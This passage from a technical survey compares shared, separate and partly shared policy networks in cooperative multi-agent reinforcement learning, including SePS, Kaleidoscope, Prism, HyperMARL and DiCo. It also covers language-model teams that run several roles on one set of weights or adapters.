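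Separate policies beat shared ones by 10 to 13 points on three drills, lost by 6 points on corners, and nearly tied on the other two. Fu's group concluded that separate policies are worth trying when a team is small.

In this experiment, each agent received its own reward for scoring and for moving the ball forward, rather than one shared by the team. In the PPO study, every agent received the sum of these rewards. Fu and colleagues also used the summed reward in an extra test of HAPPO, which gives each agent its own policy. The table gives all four sets of results as percentages of successful attempts.

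| Drill | ID-conditioned, own rewards | Separate, own rewards | One network, team reward | Separate (HAPPO), team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one and a goalkeeper | 90.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 95.1 |
| Counter-attack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 | 87.8 | 54.1 |
| Counter-attack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 | 77.4 | 29.2 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 | 65.5 | 35.4 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 | 94.9 | 93.5 |
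| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 98.7 |

Comparisons across the whole table aren't controlled, since the algorithms differ and the third column gives averages while the others give medians. Even so, the choice of reward seems to matter more than whether agents share a network. On "pass and shoot", success roughly doubled with a team reward, both with one network and with several. This may be because an agent rewarded for its own progress with the ball has a reason not to pass it.

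The advantage of separate policies on the easy counter-attack also reversed under the team reward. HAPPO's results had standard deviations of 36 to 44 points on both counter-attacks and on corners, so some runs learned the drill and others failed almost completely.

Football has also been used to test rewarding agents for behaving differently from one another. CDS, a 2021 method, adds such a reward to value learning. In the PPO paper's comparison, plain QMIX succeeded on 3% to 16% of attempts in each of six drills. CDS succeeded on 58% or more in five of them, but only 4% on corners. A single network trained with MAPPO and no such bonus matched or beat CDS on all six. The bonus may have helped mainly by making value learning explore more, in which case a method that already explores well would not need it.

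### One agent for each part of a robot

Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of a simulated robot among several agents, which have to make it walk, swim or reach for something. In six-agent HalfCheetah, for example, each agent controls one joint of a two-legged runner. The robot's body determines each agent's role, so this is where separate policies should do best.

Feng and colleagues tested three arrangements on six of these tasks: one network shared by all agents, a separate network for each agent, and networks that share every layer except the last. The table gives the average reward for two of their four algorithms. Higher is better, and Reacher's rewards are negative, so its best score is the one closest to zero.

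| Task and agents | MAPPO, one network | MAPPO, own last layer | MAPPO, separate | FP3O, one network | FP3O, own last layer | FP3O, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 2 | −45.4 | −33.4 | −31.4 | −32.7 | −34.6 | −26.5 |
| Ant, 2 | 1,939 | 2,307 | 1,825 | 2,617 | 3,115 | 2,794 |
| Walker, 2 | 1,684 | 2,749 | 2,303 | 2,517 | 3,132 | 3,562 |
| Hopper, 3 | 3,373 | 2,678 | 3,390 | 3,514 | 2,986 | 3,560 |
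| HalfCheetah, 6 | 3,171 | 4,433 | 4,104 | 4,128 | 4,879 | 4,793 |
| Swimmer, 8 | 409 | 366 | 303 | 419 | 403 | 379 |

Partly shared networks had the highest average in 12 of the 24 comparisons (four algorithms on six tasks), separate networks in 8 and a single network in 4. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but some are clear. On HalfCheetah, MAPPO scored 3,171 ± 117 with a single network and 4,433 ± 196 with individual last layers.

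The pattern has two exceptions. On Swimmer, a single network was best for every algorithm except IPPO, which hardly learned to swim. Each of the eight agents controls two neighbouring joints of a long chain, so their jobs are presumably much more alike than those of agents controlling a hip and an ankle. On Hopper, partial sharing did worse than both alternatives with three of the four algorithms, so it isn't always a safe compromise between them.

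In 2026, Kim and colleagues also found that separate policies beat a shared one on this benchmark, but their setup almost guarantees this result. Every agent observes the whole robot, so they all receive the same input, and the training algorithm produces deterministic policies. Without an ID, agents sharing a policy must therefore output the same commands, apart from any noise. When one agent controls the front leg of HalfCheetah and another controls the hind leg, both legs get the same three commands at every step. This is the XOR problem again, so the result can't show that the legs need separate weights.

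Kim's group also found that, on a four-agent version of Ant, a shared network with IDs did worse than one that gives each agent its own adjustment to the shared weights. As in the interference experiments, an ID may therefore not be enough here, even though it makes any set of behaviours possible in principle.

### A broader test in 2025

StarCraft, football and simulated runners are a narrow sample of cooperative tasks. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 control tasks based on real robots or real data, in which agents operate robotic hands, fly drones, manage traffic or regulate voltage in a power grid. They changed one training setting at a time, including whether the agents shared weights.

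On average, parameter sharing lowered the teams' reward in normal conditions, their reward under disturbances such as sensor noise, and their ability to recover afterwards. Li and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for this effect. Their test seems to treat the three measures as separate observations, since it used 162 pairs, which equals 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures. The measures come from the same trained teams, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

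When Li's group repeated the comparison on standard benchmarks, sharing improved results on SMAC but not on Multi-Agent MuJoCo or on a set of simple tasks with moving particles. This doesn't mean that sharing is popular only because of SMAC, since it also did better in Kim's foraging and SMACv2 experiments and in the warehouse.

Li and colleagues recommend sharing for homogeneous agents and separate policies for heterogeneous ones. A further analysis of their data supports the first half of this advice, at a modest level of significance ($p < 0.05$). The advice is hard to apply when it is unclear which kind of agents one has. The traffic tasks in the study all have identical observation and action spaces, which makes them homogeneous under the PPO researchers' definition. Yet Li's group names traffic as an environment where agents need distinct strategies, presumably because each junction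 or vehicle has its own place in the network. The RNA-designing agents in *CocoRNA* are similar in that each works on its own assigned part of the problem, and they did slightly worse with a shared policy.

Li's group also suggests that sharing makes a team more vulnerable, because the policy adapts to teammates that act as it would and performs badly when a disturbance changes their behavior. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the results for the corridor robots described earlier, whose shared policy worked in simulation and often failed with noisy sensors.

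These recent comparisons all use the same training settings for every arrangement. This is fairer than the older practice of comparing a tuned method with someone else's published numbers, but it doesn't give every arrangement an equal chance, because a learning rate that suits a network learning from ten agents may be wrong for one that learns from a single agent. Li's group found that training settings had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm on 9 of the 18 tasks, so tuning each arrangement separately could plausibly change which one performs best.

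### New behaviour, same score

Win rates don't show whether the agents divided the work. Fu and colleagues examined behaviour directly for auto-regressive policies, in which agents choose in turn and see the choices already made. All the agents shared one network, without IDs.

On a map where two marines fight one zealot, marines with an auto-regressive policy learned to stand still and take turns shooting. The zealot runs towards whichever marine shot last, so it kept changing direction and died before reaching either of them. Policies that act simultaneously learned to keep both marines moving away from the zealot. Both the auto-regressive policy and MAPPO won 100% of battles on this map.

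With three stalkers against five zealots, the auto-regressive team spread out to different corners, so each stalker faced only one or two enemies. Fu's group never saw the simultaneous policies do this, even when each agent had its own network. The auto-regressive and ID-conditioned policies both won 100% of battles, while separate policies won 93.8%.

In the football drill with three attackers, the auto-regressive team passed the ball between all three players before scoring, while the simultaneous policies took long shots from outside the penalty area. The auto-regressive team succeeded on 92.7% of attempts, compared with 90.7% for the ID-conditioned policy and 90.2% for separate policies.

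In these examples, a single network produced more coordinated behaviour than separate networks did, but the coordination brought little or no extra reward. Fu and colleagues found the examples by watching replays, and note that distinct strategies are hard to spot by eye in games this complex. Scores were already close to 100%, so even a much better division of labour could have raised them by only a few points.

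## Methods that share part of the network

When Feng and colleagues compared networks on simulated robots, agents that shared every layer except the last scored best more often than agents that shared everything or nothing. In other methods, groups of agents share a policy, agents switch off different parts of a common network, or one network generates the weights of every agent's policy. Some methods also add a reward or constraint that pushes agents to behave differently. All these methods are meant to keep the pooled experience of a shared policy while reducing gradient interference, where updates from different agents cancel.

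### One policy for each group

Christianos and colleagues designed Selective Parameter Sharing, or SePS, for tasks like Blind-particle Spread, where agents can't see their own colour. It sorts the agents into groups before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The agents take random actions, and their observations, actions and rewards go into a common store.
2. An encoder network receives only an agent's ID and outputs a bell curve, from which the method draws a list of five numbers, $z$.
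3. A decoder network receives $z$ together with the agent's observation and action, and predicts the agent's next observation and reward.
4. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups the agents whose bell curves have nearby centres.
5. Each group gets one policy, which its members train together.

The observation and action bypass the encoder, so $z$ can only carry information about how one agent differs from another. Two agents of the same colour earn similar rewards for similar moves, so their values of $z$ end up close together. The groups matched the colours in every run, although no agent observes a colour.

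The table gives the total return in some of the tasks, where higher is better.

| Task | Separate policies | ID-conditioned shared policy | SePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-particle Spread, 30 agents, 5 colours, different observations | −398 | −948 | −374 |
| The same, 200 agents, 4 colours | Too costly to train | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, 2 colours | 0.3 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| StarCraft map MMM2, 10 units | 72 | 168 | 179 |

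The gain over the ID-conditioned policy is large when agents cannot observe how they differ from one another. On MMM2, where each unit observes its own type, the gain is well within the variation between runs.

SePS requires the number of groups as an input. In a warehouse with nine robots of three colours, extra groups did little harm, but the return fell when there were too few. Christianos and colleagues also tried choosing the number with a standard index of cluster quality, which reliably gave the one an expert would have chosen.

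A more basic limitation is that SePS groups agents by how the environment responds to them. The two agents in the XOR game receive the same observations and rewards, so SePS would give them one policy and they would earn ½ again. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that early data can lead to the wrong groups if agents have the same task at first and different tasks later. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results of SePS in foraging and SMACv2 to its reliance on early data.

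Hu and colleagues' method, HetDPS, regroups the agents at regular intervals during training. It measures how differently the environment responds to each pair of agents, combining several kinds of difference into one distance. It then groups the agents with a clustering algorithm that determines the number of groups automatically. Each new group inherits the network of the old group with which it overlaps most. If agents 1, 2 and 3 shared a network and agent 3 now forms its own group, agents 1 and 2 keep the network and agent 3 continues training with a copy of it. When groups merge, HetDPS combines their networks.

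Two StarCraft maps with the same ten units show that the right grouping of agents depends on the task as well as the units. On MMM2, the distances between the agents' policies matched the three unit types. On the easier map MMM, they often didn't, and the agents' policies became more similar. Hu and colleagues also found that identical units can develop different roles through their interactions.

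Hu and colleagues report that the interval between regroupings hardly matters, since results changed little for intervals from 20 to 2,000 updates. But they tested this on a task where agents have fixed colours, so a good early grouping stays good. At the longest interval, a run of 5,000 updates regroups the agents only twice. The method trained at 0.71 times the speed of a fully shared policy, slower than separate policies, which reached 0.95 times, though Hu and colleagues don't consider the slowdown significant.

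### One network with parts switched off

In *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024), the agents share one network, and each agent has a learned mask over its weights. If a layer has the weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), and agent 1's mask removes the second weight while agent 2's removes the third, then agent 1 uses (0.8, 0, 0.5) and agent 2 uses (0.8, −0.3, 0). Both agents train the first weight, but only agent 2 trains the second and only agent 1 trains the third. An added training objective encourages the masks to differ. In SMACv2, where an agent's unit type changes between battles, there is one mask per unit type instead of one per agent.

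Sharing part of the network can work well. In a test by Tessera and colleagues, Kaleidoscope scored 6,161 on the simulated robot Ant, against 5,270 for separate policies, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. On three other robots, the intervals overlapped. Kaleidoscope also trains five critics, which may account for some of its advantage.

Masks don't save memory, however. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs and a team of $n$ agents, a mask for every weight requires more numbers than separate layers do:

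| Arrangement | Numbers to store during training | 10 agents, $d = 64$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared layer | $d^2$ | 4,096 |
| Separate layers | $nd^2$ | 40,960 |
| Shared layer and a mask on every weight | $(n+1)d^2$ | 45,056 |
| Prism | $2d^2 + d + nd$ | 8,896 |

Prism, Kim and colleagues' method, shrinks the masks by rewriting each weight matrix as a singular value decomposition:

$$W = U \,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s})\, V^\top$$

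The layer measures its input along each column of $V$, multiplies the result by the matching number in $\mathbf{s}$, and sends it out along the matching column of $U$. All agents share $U$ and $V$, the directions, and each agent adjusts some of the strengths in $\mathbf{s}$. About half of the strengths are the same for everyone. For the rest, agent $i$'s mask is

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{s}}{\max(\mathbf{s})} - \mathbf{c}_i\right)$$

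where $\mathbf{c}_i$ is a list of learned thresholds between 0 and 1. Suppose the adjustable strengths are (4, 2, 1), which become (1, 0.5, 0.25) after division by the largest. If agent 1's thresholds are (0.2, 0.6, 0.1), its mask is (0.8, 0, 0.15) and its strengths are (3.2, 0, 0.15). With thresholds of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), agent 2's strengths are (0.4, 0.8, 0). The agents share the first direction, and each has one of the other two to itself.

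Kim and colleagues used a simulated swimmer with many joints to measure the share of total storage taken up by the agents' individual extra parts. As the number of agents grew from two to 1,024, this share rose from 66% to 99.9% in Kaleidoscope and from 0.2% to 15% in Prism.

Prism's rewards were generally as good as or better than those of the other sharing methods in foraging, SMACv2 and Multi-Agent MuJoCo. On a four-agent version of Ant, Kim and colleagues also tested the ID-conditioned shared policy with its weights rewritten in the decomposed form, but without masks. This change alone improved the policy's results, and the full method improved them further. Some of Prism's advantage therefore comes from the decomposition, which a fully shared policy could also use.

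### One network that generates the others

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In HyperMARL, Tessera and colleagues give each agent an embedding $e_i$, a short list of learned numbers, and a hypernetwork $h$ with weights $\psi$ turns it into the weights of that agent's policy:

$$\theta_i = h_\psi(e_i)$$

Each agent runs its own policy on its own observations, while training updates $\psi$ and the embeddings. All the agents therefore train the same hypernetwork, even though their policies can differ in every weight.

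In the simplest version, the embedding is a one-hot ID and $\theta_i = W_i + b$, where $W_i$ is agent $i$'s own row of weights and all agents share $b$. Without $b$, the agents have completely separate policies.

The linear hypernetwork already reduces the conflict in the earlier example of two robots that must go in opposite directions. With ten observation inputs, the cosine similarity between the robots' gradients was −0.91 under the ID-conditioned policy. Under the linear hypernetwork, each robot's gradient is split equally between its own row and $b$, and only the parts in $b$ conflict. The similarity is −½ for any number of inputs, so larger observations no longer make the conflict worse.

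#### The chain-rule argument

Tessera and colleagues argue that hypernetworks separate an agent's identity from the noise in its observations. By the chain rule, the gradient for the hypernetwork's weights is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i Z_i, \qquad D_i = \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i), \qquad Z_i = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\right]$$

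$Z_i$ is the usual policy gradient for agent $i$'s own weights and contains all the randomness from its observations, actions and rewards. $D_i$ describes how agent $i$'s weights change with $\psi$. It depends only on $\psi$ and the embedding, so it is the same for every sample in a batch. Each update therefore averages an agent's noisy samples and then applies the fixed transformation $D_i$ to the average. In an ID-conditioned policy, by contrast, the ID and the observation pass through the same layers, so the effect of each sample on the shared weights depends on both.

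The equation still allows interference. If two agents have similar embeddings, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are similar, so opposite values of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ still cancel. Noise that affects several agents at once also remains, because the variance of the whole gradient includes the covariances between the agents' $Z_i$.

In the food-collecting task Dispersion, HyperMARL's gradients had lower variance than those of an ID-conditioned policy. Its agents learned to split up as well as agents with separate policies did, and their System Neural Diversity (the average distance between agents' policies) was about as high. When Tessera and colleagues fed the observation into the hypernetwork along with the embedding, so that the two were no longer separate, performance fell on both Dispersion and Humanoid, a task in which a different agent controls each of a simulated body's 17 joints.

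#### Results in 22 scenarios

HyperMARL was competitive with the best alternatives in most of the 22 scenarios, which had between 2 and 30 agents. The table gives the total reward in Blind-particle Spread, where the researchers could also compare HyperMARL with SePS.

| Agents and colours | Separate policies | ID-conditioned shared policy | SePS | HyperMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −217 | −228 | −202 | −191 |
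| 30 agents, 3 colours | −415 | −430 | −407 | −398 |
| 30 agents, 5 equal groups | −403 | −835 | −422 | −418 |
| 30 agents, 5 uneven groups | −411 | −781 | −412 | −390 |

The results for HyperMARL and SePS are statistically indistinguishable in all four rows, but HyperMARL, unlike SePS, doesn't need to group the agents in advance. HyperMARL also scored higher than Kaleidoscope on three of four simulated robots, again with overlapping confidence intervals. The HalfCheetah comparison is very weak evidence because HyperMARL's interval ran from about 3,500 to 8,800.

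In another set of simulated robots, HyperMARL had the highest score on three of four tasks, and it was the only method with a shared policy network that learned Humanoid reliably. One of its rivals there was HAPPO, which gives each agent a separate policy and updates the agents one at a time. After agent 1's update, HAPPO multiplies the advantage of every recorded sample by

$$\frac{\pi_1^{\text{new}}(a_1 \mid h_1)}{\pi_1^{\text{old}}(a_1 \mid h_1)}$$

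before it updates agent 2, and it adds another such factor for each further agent. Agent 2 thus learns from old data as if agent 1 had already changed.

The XOR game shows why HAPPO's sequential updates help. Suppose both agents play 0 with probability 0.9, so they earn 0.18 on average. Each would do better by playing 1, but if both do so with probability 0.9, they still earn 0.18. Under HAPPO, agent 1 switches first. The samples in which agent 1 played 1 then count nine times as much as before, and in those samples 0 was the better choice for agent 2. Agent 2 therefore keeps playing 0, and the pair earns 0.82. Actual updates take smaller steps. HyperMARL matched HAPPO on Humanoid while updating all the agents in parallel.

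HyperMARL can also learn similar behaviour. It did about as well as fully shared policies on SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft benchmarks. In Navigation, the embeddings of four agents started out at right angles, a cosine distance of 1. The average distance fell to 0.88 when all the agents had the same goal and was 1.01 when they had different goals. The drop is statistically significant but small, so most of the similarity in behaviour must come from the hypernetwork's weights.

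For small teams, the version of HyperMARL with hidden layers has more weights than separate policies do, so it needs more memory. Its size barely grows as the team gets larger.

### Rewards and constraints that push agents apart

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give agents an extra reward for behaviour that reveals who is acting. Their method, CDS, maximises the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory $\tau$:

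$$I(\tau; \mathrm{id}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\tau \mid \mathrm{id})}{p(\tau)}\right]$$

The diversity bonus is zero if every agent produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities. One part of it compares each agent's action probabilities with the team's average. If one agent goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5, and this part gives each agent $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it gives each agent $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Another part rewards agents for reaching observations that their teammates would not.

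CDS also splits the network. Each agent's action value is the sum of a shared value and an individual one, $Q_i = Q^S + Q_i^I$, and a penalty keeps the individual part small unless it is useful. In a game where four agents start in a central room and collect dots in four outer rooms, the agents relied more on their individual values to choose different rooms and more on the shared values to find dots inside them.

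Without this penalty, CDS did much worse on a football counter-attack and on the StarCraft map corridor, where it fell to about the level of QPLEX, the method CDS builds on. A variant that kept the diversity reward but put everything in one ID-conditioned network did even worse than QPLEX on the counter-attack, though it did acceptably on corridor.

Diversity Control, or DiCo, sets the amount of difference in advance. In *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok, 2024), each agent's policy output is a shared part $\pi_h$ plus an individual deviation $\delta_i$:

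$$\pi_i(o) = \pi_h(o) + \frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\, \delta_i(o)$$

Here $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the target for System Neural Diversity, and $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the current diversity of the deviations. If two agents' deviations are +0.2 and −0.2, they are 0.4 apart. A target of 1.2 triples them to +0.6 and −0.6, and a target of zero makes both agents follow the shared policy. According to *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), this rescaling guarantees that the team's diversity equals the target. But the match is only approximate during training, because the algorithm uses a running average for $\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$, which lags when the deviations change quickly.

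#### When agents should act alike

Forced diversity lowers the reward when the best policies are similar. Suppose two agents should both apply force $a^*$, and each loses the square of its error. If DiCo holds them 1.2 apart, the best they can do is $a^* + 0.6$ and $a^* - 0.6$, so each loses 0.36. More training can't remove this loss, because the constraint rules out the best joint policy. The loss can be smaller if the agents' actions matter less at other observations, since the target applies to the average over all observations.

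A diversity bonus can change which policy is best, although it doesn't rule any out. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and CDS's action bonus has weight $\beta$. Agents that always act alike earn 1 and no bonus, while agents that always choose different actions earn only the bonus, $0.69\beta$, which is more than 1 if $\beta$ exceeds 1.44. With ten agents and ten actions, the bonus can reach $\beta \ln 10 \approx 2.3\beta$, and the threshold falls to 0.43.

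Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) found that CDS did worse than their own method, *R3DM*, on all the SMACv2 maps they tried. They attribute this to CDS's reward for making every agent's trajectory distinct, which produces fragmented behaviour. CDS is also at a disadvantage because an agent's identity means little in SMACv2. *R3DM* instead rewards differences between roles, so agents with the same role can act alike. On one StarCraft map, teams with between two and eight roles reached about the same final performance, but teams with three roles learned fastest.

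Choosing the right amount of diversity in advance is also difficult. Tessera and colleagues tried several diversity targets for DiCo in Navigation, with four or eight agents and with some or all of them having different goals. The best setting was −1 in all four cases. The target is a distance, which can't be negative, so −1 presumably means that DiCo worked best without a target.

This risk is smaller with masks. Prism's diversity objective rewards agents for using different directions in the network, but different directions can still lead to the same action. This may be why Prism did well in foraging and SMACv2, where agents mostly need to behave alike.

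### Policies with several modes

Terry and colleagues' lemma shows that one policy can reproduce any set of separate policies if no two agents ever receive the same input. *Towards Complete Multi-Agent Coordination Policy Learning via Denoising Maximum Entropy Optimization* (ICML 2026) builds on the same idea. Its method, Dspic, learns a role embedding for each agent, turns it into a matrix and projects the agent's observation with that matrix. A constraint pushes the matrices towards orthogonality so that different agents' inputs hardly overlap.

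In an idealised version with two agents, agent 1's observation $(x, y)$ becomes $(x, y, 0, 0)$ and agent 2's becomes $(0, 0, x, y)$. The agents' gradients then change different weights in the first layer, so they can't interfere there, but the agents can share what they learn only in later layers.

Dividing the inputs in this way makes the shared policy's task more varied, so Dspic uses a diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated action probabilities. *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) explains that such a policy starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it into an action, using a network that receives the observation. The usual policy for continuous actions is a single bell curve. If a robot can pass an obstacle at −1 or +1, a bell curve that covers both options has its peak at 0, where the obstacle is. A diffusion policy can have a peak, or mode, on each side.

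A policy with several modes doesn't solve the coordination problem by itself, because two robots that each pick a side at random still clash half the time, as in the XOR game. In a cooperative task, multiple modes probably help most during training, because they let agents explore several good solutions before settling on one. The researchers report that Dspic learned from fewer samples than existing methods on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, SMAC, SMACv2 and foraging.

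### Comparisons with a tuned shared policy

A new method should beat a well-tuned ID-conditioned shared policy, which is much simpler. One of Tessera's experiments, on a SMAX map with 20 agents, shows how much tuning matters. The researchers trained a shared policy at three learning rates and HyperMARL at the same rates with eight network designs. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Learning rate | Shared policy | HyperMARL, worst design | HyperMARL, best design |
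|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| 0.0003 | 30.5 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| 0.0005 | 42.1 | 8.6 | 44.6 |

Changing the learning rate quadrupled the shared policy's win rate, while the gap between the shared policy and the best HyperMARL design never exceeded about seven points. Picking the best of eight designs also gives HyperMARL an advantage by chance. The shared policy did best at the highest learning rate tested, so an even higher one might have improved it further.

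All the methods below have faced an ID-conditioned shared policy, but under different conditions:

| Method | Rival ID-conditioned policy | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| SePS | Trained with the same algorithm, A2C | Searched on one task per benchmark, including for the rivals |
| HetDPS | Trained with MAPPO | Same HetDPS settings on every task, and official code for rivals where available |
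| Kaleidoscope and Prism | Trained with QMIX or MATD3, in Kim's tests | Common settings based on Kaleidoscope's, with Prism's own settings chosen for each benchmark |
| HyperMARL, Blind-particle Spread | Trained with A2C | Searched for HyperMARL in each scenario, and original settings for rivals |
| HyperMARL and DiCo, Navigation | Trained with IPPO | Searched for every method with four and eight agents |
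| CDS | QMIX and QPLEX with agent IDs | Same five random seeds, but no comparison with MAPPO |

CDS is the clearest example of a method tested without a strong baseline, because a MAPPO network with no diversity reward later matched or beat it in football. The gains of SePS and HyperMARL in Blind-particle Spread with five colours are more convincing. An ID-conditioned policy scored about half as well there, and the earlier test with wider networks suggests that the size of its network did not cause the gap.

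In Navigation, where every method got its own hyperparameter search, the ID-conditioned shared policy performed about as well as HyperMARL in teams of two and four, but HyperMARL did better with eight agents. Even these searches covered only three learning rates and two limits on the size of each update. The shared policy always did best at the lowest learning rate, so its best setting may again lie outside the range tested.

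## Language-model teams that run on the same weights

Many systems built on large language models give one model several roles, such as planner, coder and checker, and call it separately for each. Every call runs the same weights, so the team has an ID-conditioned shared policy. Each copy's input text is its history, its output text is its action, and its role prompt ("check this solution") serves as its agent ID. Since each role has its own prompt, no two roles receive the same input, so by Terry and colleagues' lemma, one large enough network could play every role as well as separate networks could.

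A network trained from scratch has to learn what a label like "agent 3" means, but a pretrained language model has already read about what checkers do, so a prompt can assign it that role. How well this works depends on the model. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one copy of an untuned Qwen3 model solve maths problems and another copy judge the solutions. The 4-billion-weight judge rejected 464 of 692 finished but wrong solutions and accepted 531 of 668 correct ones. The 1.7-billion-weight judge rejected only 22 of 987 wrong solutions, so the prompt did little to make it act as a checker.

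In a voting team, several copies with no labels answer the same problem from the same prompt, so they share a policy in the strict sense. Their answers differ only because the model picks each token (a word or part of one) at random from its probabilities. If it always took the most probable token, the voters would write the same answer. Random choice has more lasting effects here than in the one-step XOR game, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, and an early difference can lead to a different solution.

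### Assigning models to roles

*UnityMAS-O* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a software framework for training such teams by reinforcement learning. The user draws the workflow as a graph of roles $\mathcal{V}$ and chooses a mapping $\phi$ from roles to models. There are three arrangements:

- **Full sharing:** every role uses one model, so $\phi(v) = m_1$ for all $v$, and all the roles' outputs train it.
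- **Full separation:** each role has its own model, $\phi(v_i) = m_i$, which learns only from that role's outputs.
- **Partial sharing:** groups of related roles share a model.

The researchers compared two mappings of roles to models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Agents in five roles planned, searched, summarised, updated notes and answered, using models with 3 billion weights. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Both teams started at about 0.20. The team with one model peaked at 0.522, and the "independent" team peaked slightly earlier at 0.529. With only one run per team, the 0.007 gap is too small to favour either.

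The independent team was also not fully separate, because its planner and answerer shared a model. Both teams trained for the same number of steps, but the independent team had to store and update four models, so the comparison does not control for compute.

Most experiments separate only a small part of the model. They freeze the pretrained weights and train an adapter, a small addition to each weight matrix. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 parameters and leaves 16.8 million frozen. Policies with separate adapters therefore still share most of their weights, like the partly shared networks of the previous section.

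*Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps one model's weights fixed and improves only the prompts, which amounts to tuning the agent IDs. In this paper, "parameter sharing" means that each role keeps the same prompt in every round of discussion, so three roles and four rounds need three role prompts instead of twelve.

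### One adapter or one per role

Zeng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, for which they trained three kinds of team:

- In the **revision loop**, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back, up to twice on maths.
- In **voting**, three voters answer and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In **plan-and-work**, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers solve the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

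Every role received a reward of 1 if the team's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of 1,412 maths problems solved. The last column shows results for an adapter that the researchers trained on solving problems alone and then put in every role without team training.

| Team | Model size (weights) | One adapter for all roles | One adapter per role | Copies of a model trained alone |
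|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision loop | 0.6 billion | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Revision loop | 1.7 billion | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Revision loop | 4 billion | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Voting | 0.6 billion | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Voting | 1.7 billion | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Voting | 4 billion | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Plan-and-work | 0.6 billion | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Plan-and-work | 1.7 billion | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
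| Plan-and-work | 4 billion | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

The researchers repeated the experiment on programming problems, for a total of 18 comparisons between one adapter and several. Teams with one adapter per role won 13 by more than 2 points and lost one. The other four were within 2 points, which the researchers count as a tie. They trained each team only once and scored each run's best checkpoint on the same problems they had used to choose it. The runs were planned to have the same number of training steps, but they did not use the same amount of compute.

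Sharing usually sped up learning in small networks, but it slowed learning in these language-model teams, largely because of how the training method weights the roles. The method averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so a short output counts as much as a long one. In the voting team with 1.7 billion weights, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241. Averaging over many tokens cancels much of the variation between them, so the voters' longer outputs produced smaller gradients. The aggregator wrote one of the four outputs but supplied 76% to 90% of the gradient, so the shared adapter learned mostly from the aggregator, which solved no problems itself.

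When Zeng and colleagues weighted each role's loss by that role's average length, the shared adapter took 136 steps instead of 281 to make 90% of its comparable gains. Separate adapters took 109. Early in training, the weighting closed 56% of the gap between voters using shared and separate adapters. Gradient interference may explain some of the remaining gap.

With separate adapters, the same voting team's accuracy peaked at 50.9% at step 190 and fell to 40.7% by step 300, while the shared adapter was still at its best score of 46.5%. The better arrangement therefore depends on when training stops. The voters' adapter was taking three optimiser steps per training step, one for each voter. Merging them into one delayed the decline, and the team finished with higher accuracy than a single agent. The reweighted shared adapter learned faster but also declined.

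Pretraining probably also explains why the separate adapters, unlike the separate policies of the 16 warehouse robots, did not suffer from a lack of data. The 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved 46.1% of the maths problems before adapter training, so every role could earn rewards from the start.

### When several agents should learn faster than one

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, approach the question through theory. They ask how many training samples are enough to guarantee, with high probability, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one available. A single agent with $d$ trainable dimensions writes the whole response. Alternatively, $K$ agents write one segment each, and agent $i$ has $d_i$ dimensions. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the bounds are:

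| Arrangement | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| One agent | $d / \varepsilon^2$ |
| $K$ agents, with independent segments | $\max_i d_i / \varepsilon^2$ |
| $K$ agents, with segments that depend on earlier ones | $K^2 \sum_i d_i / \varepsilon^2$ |

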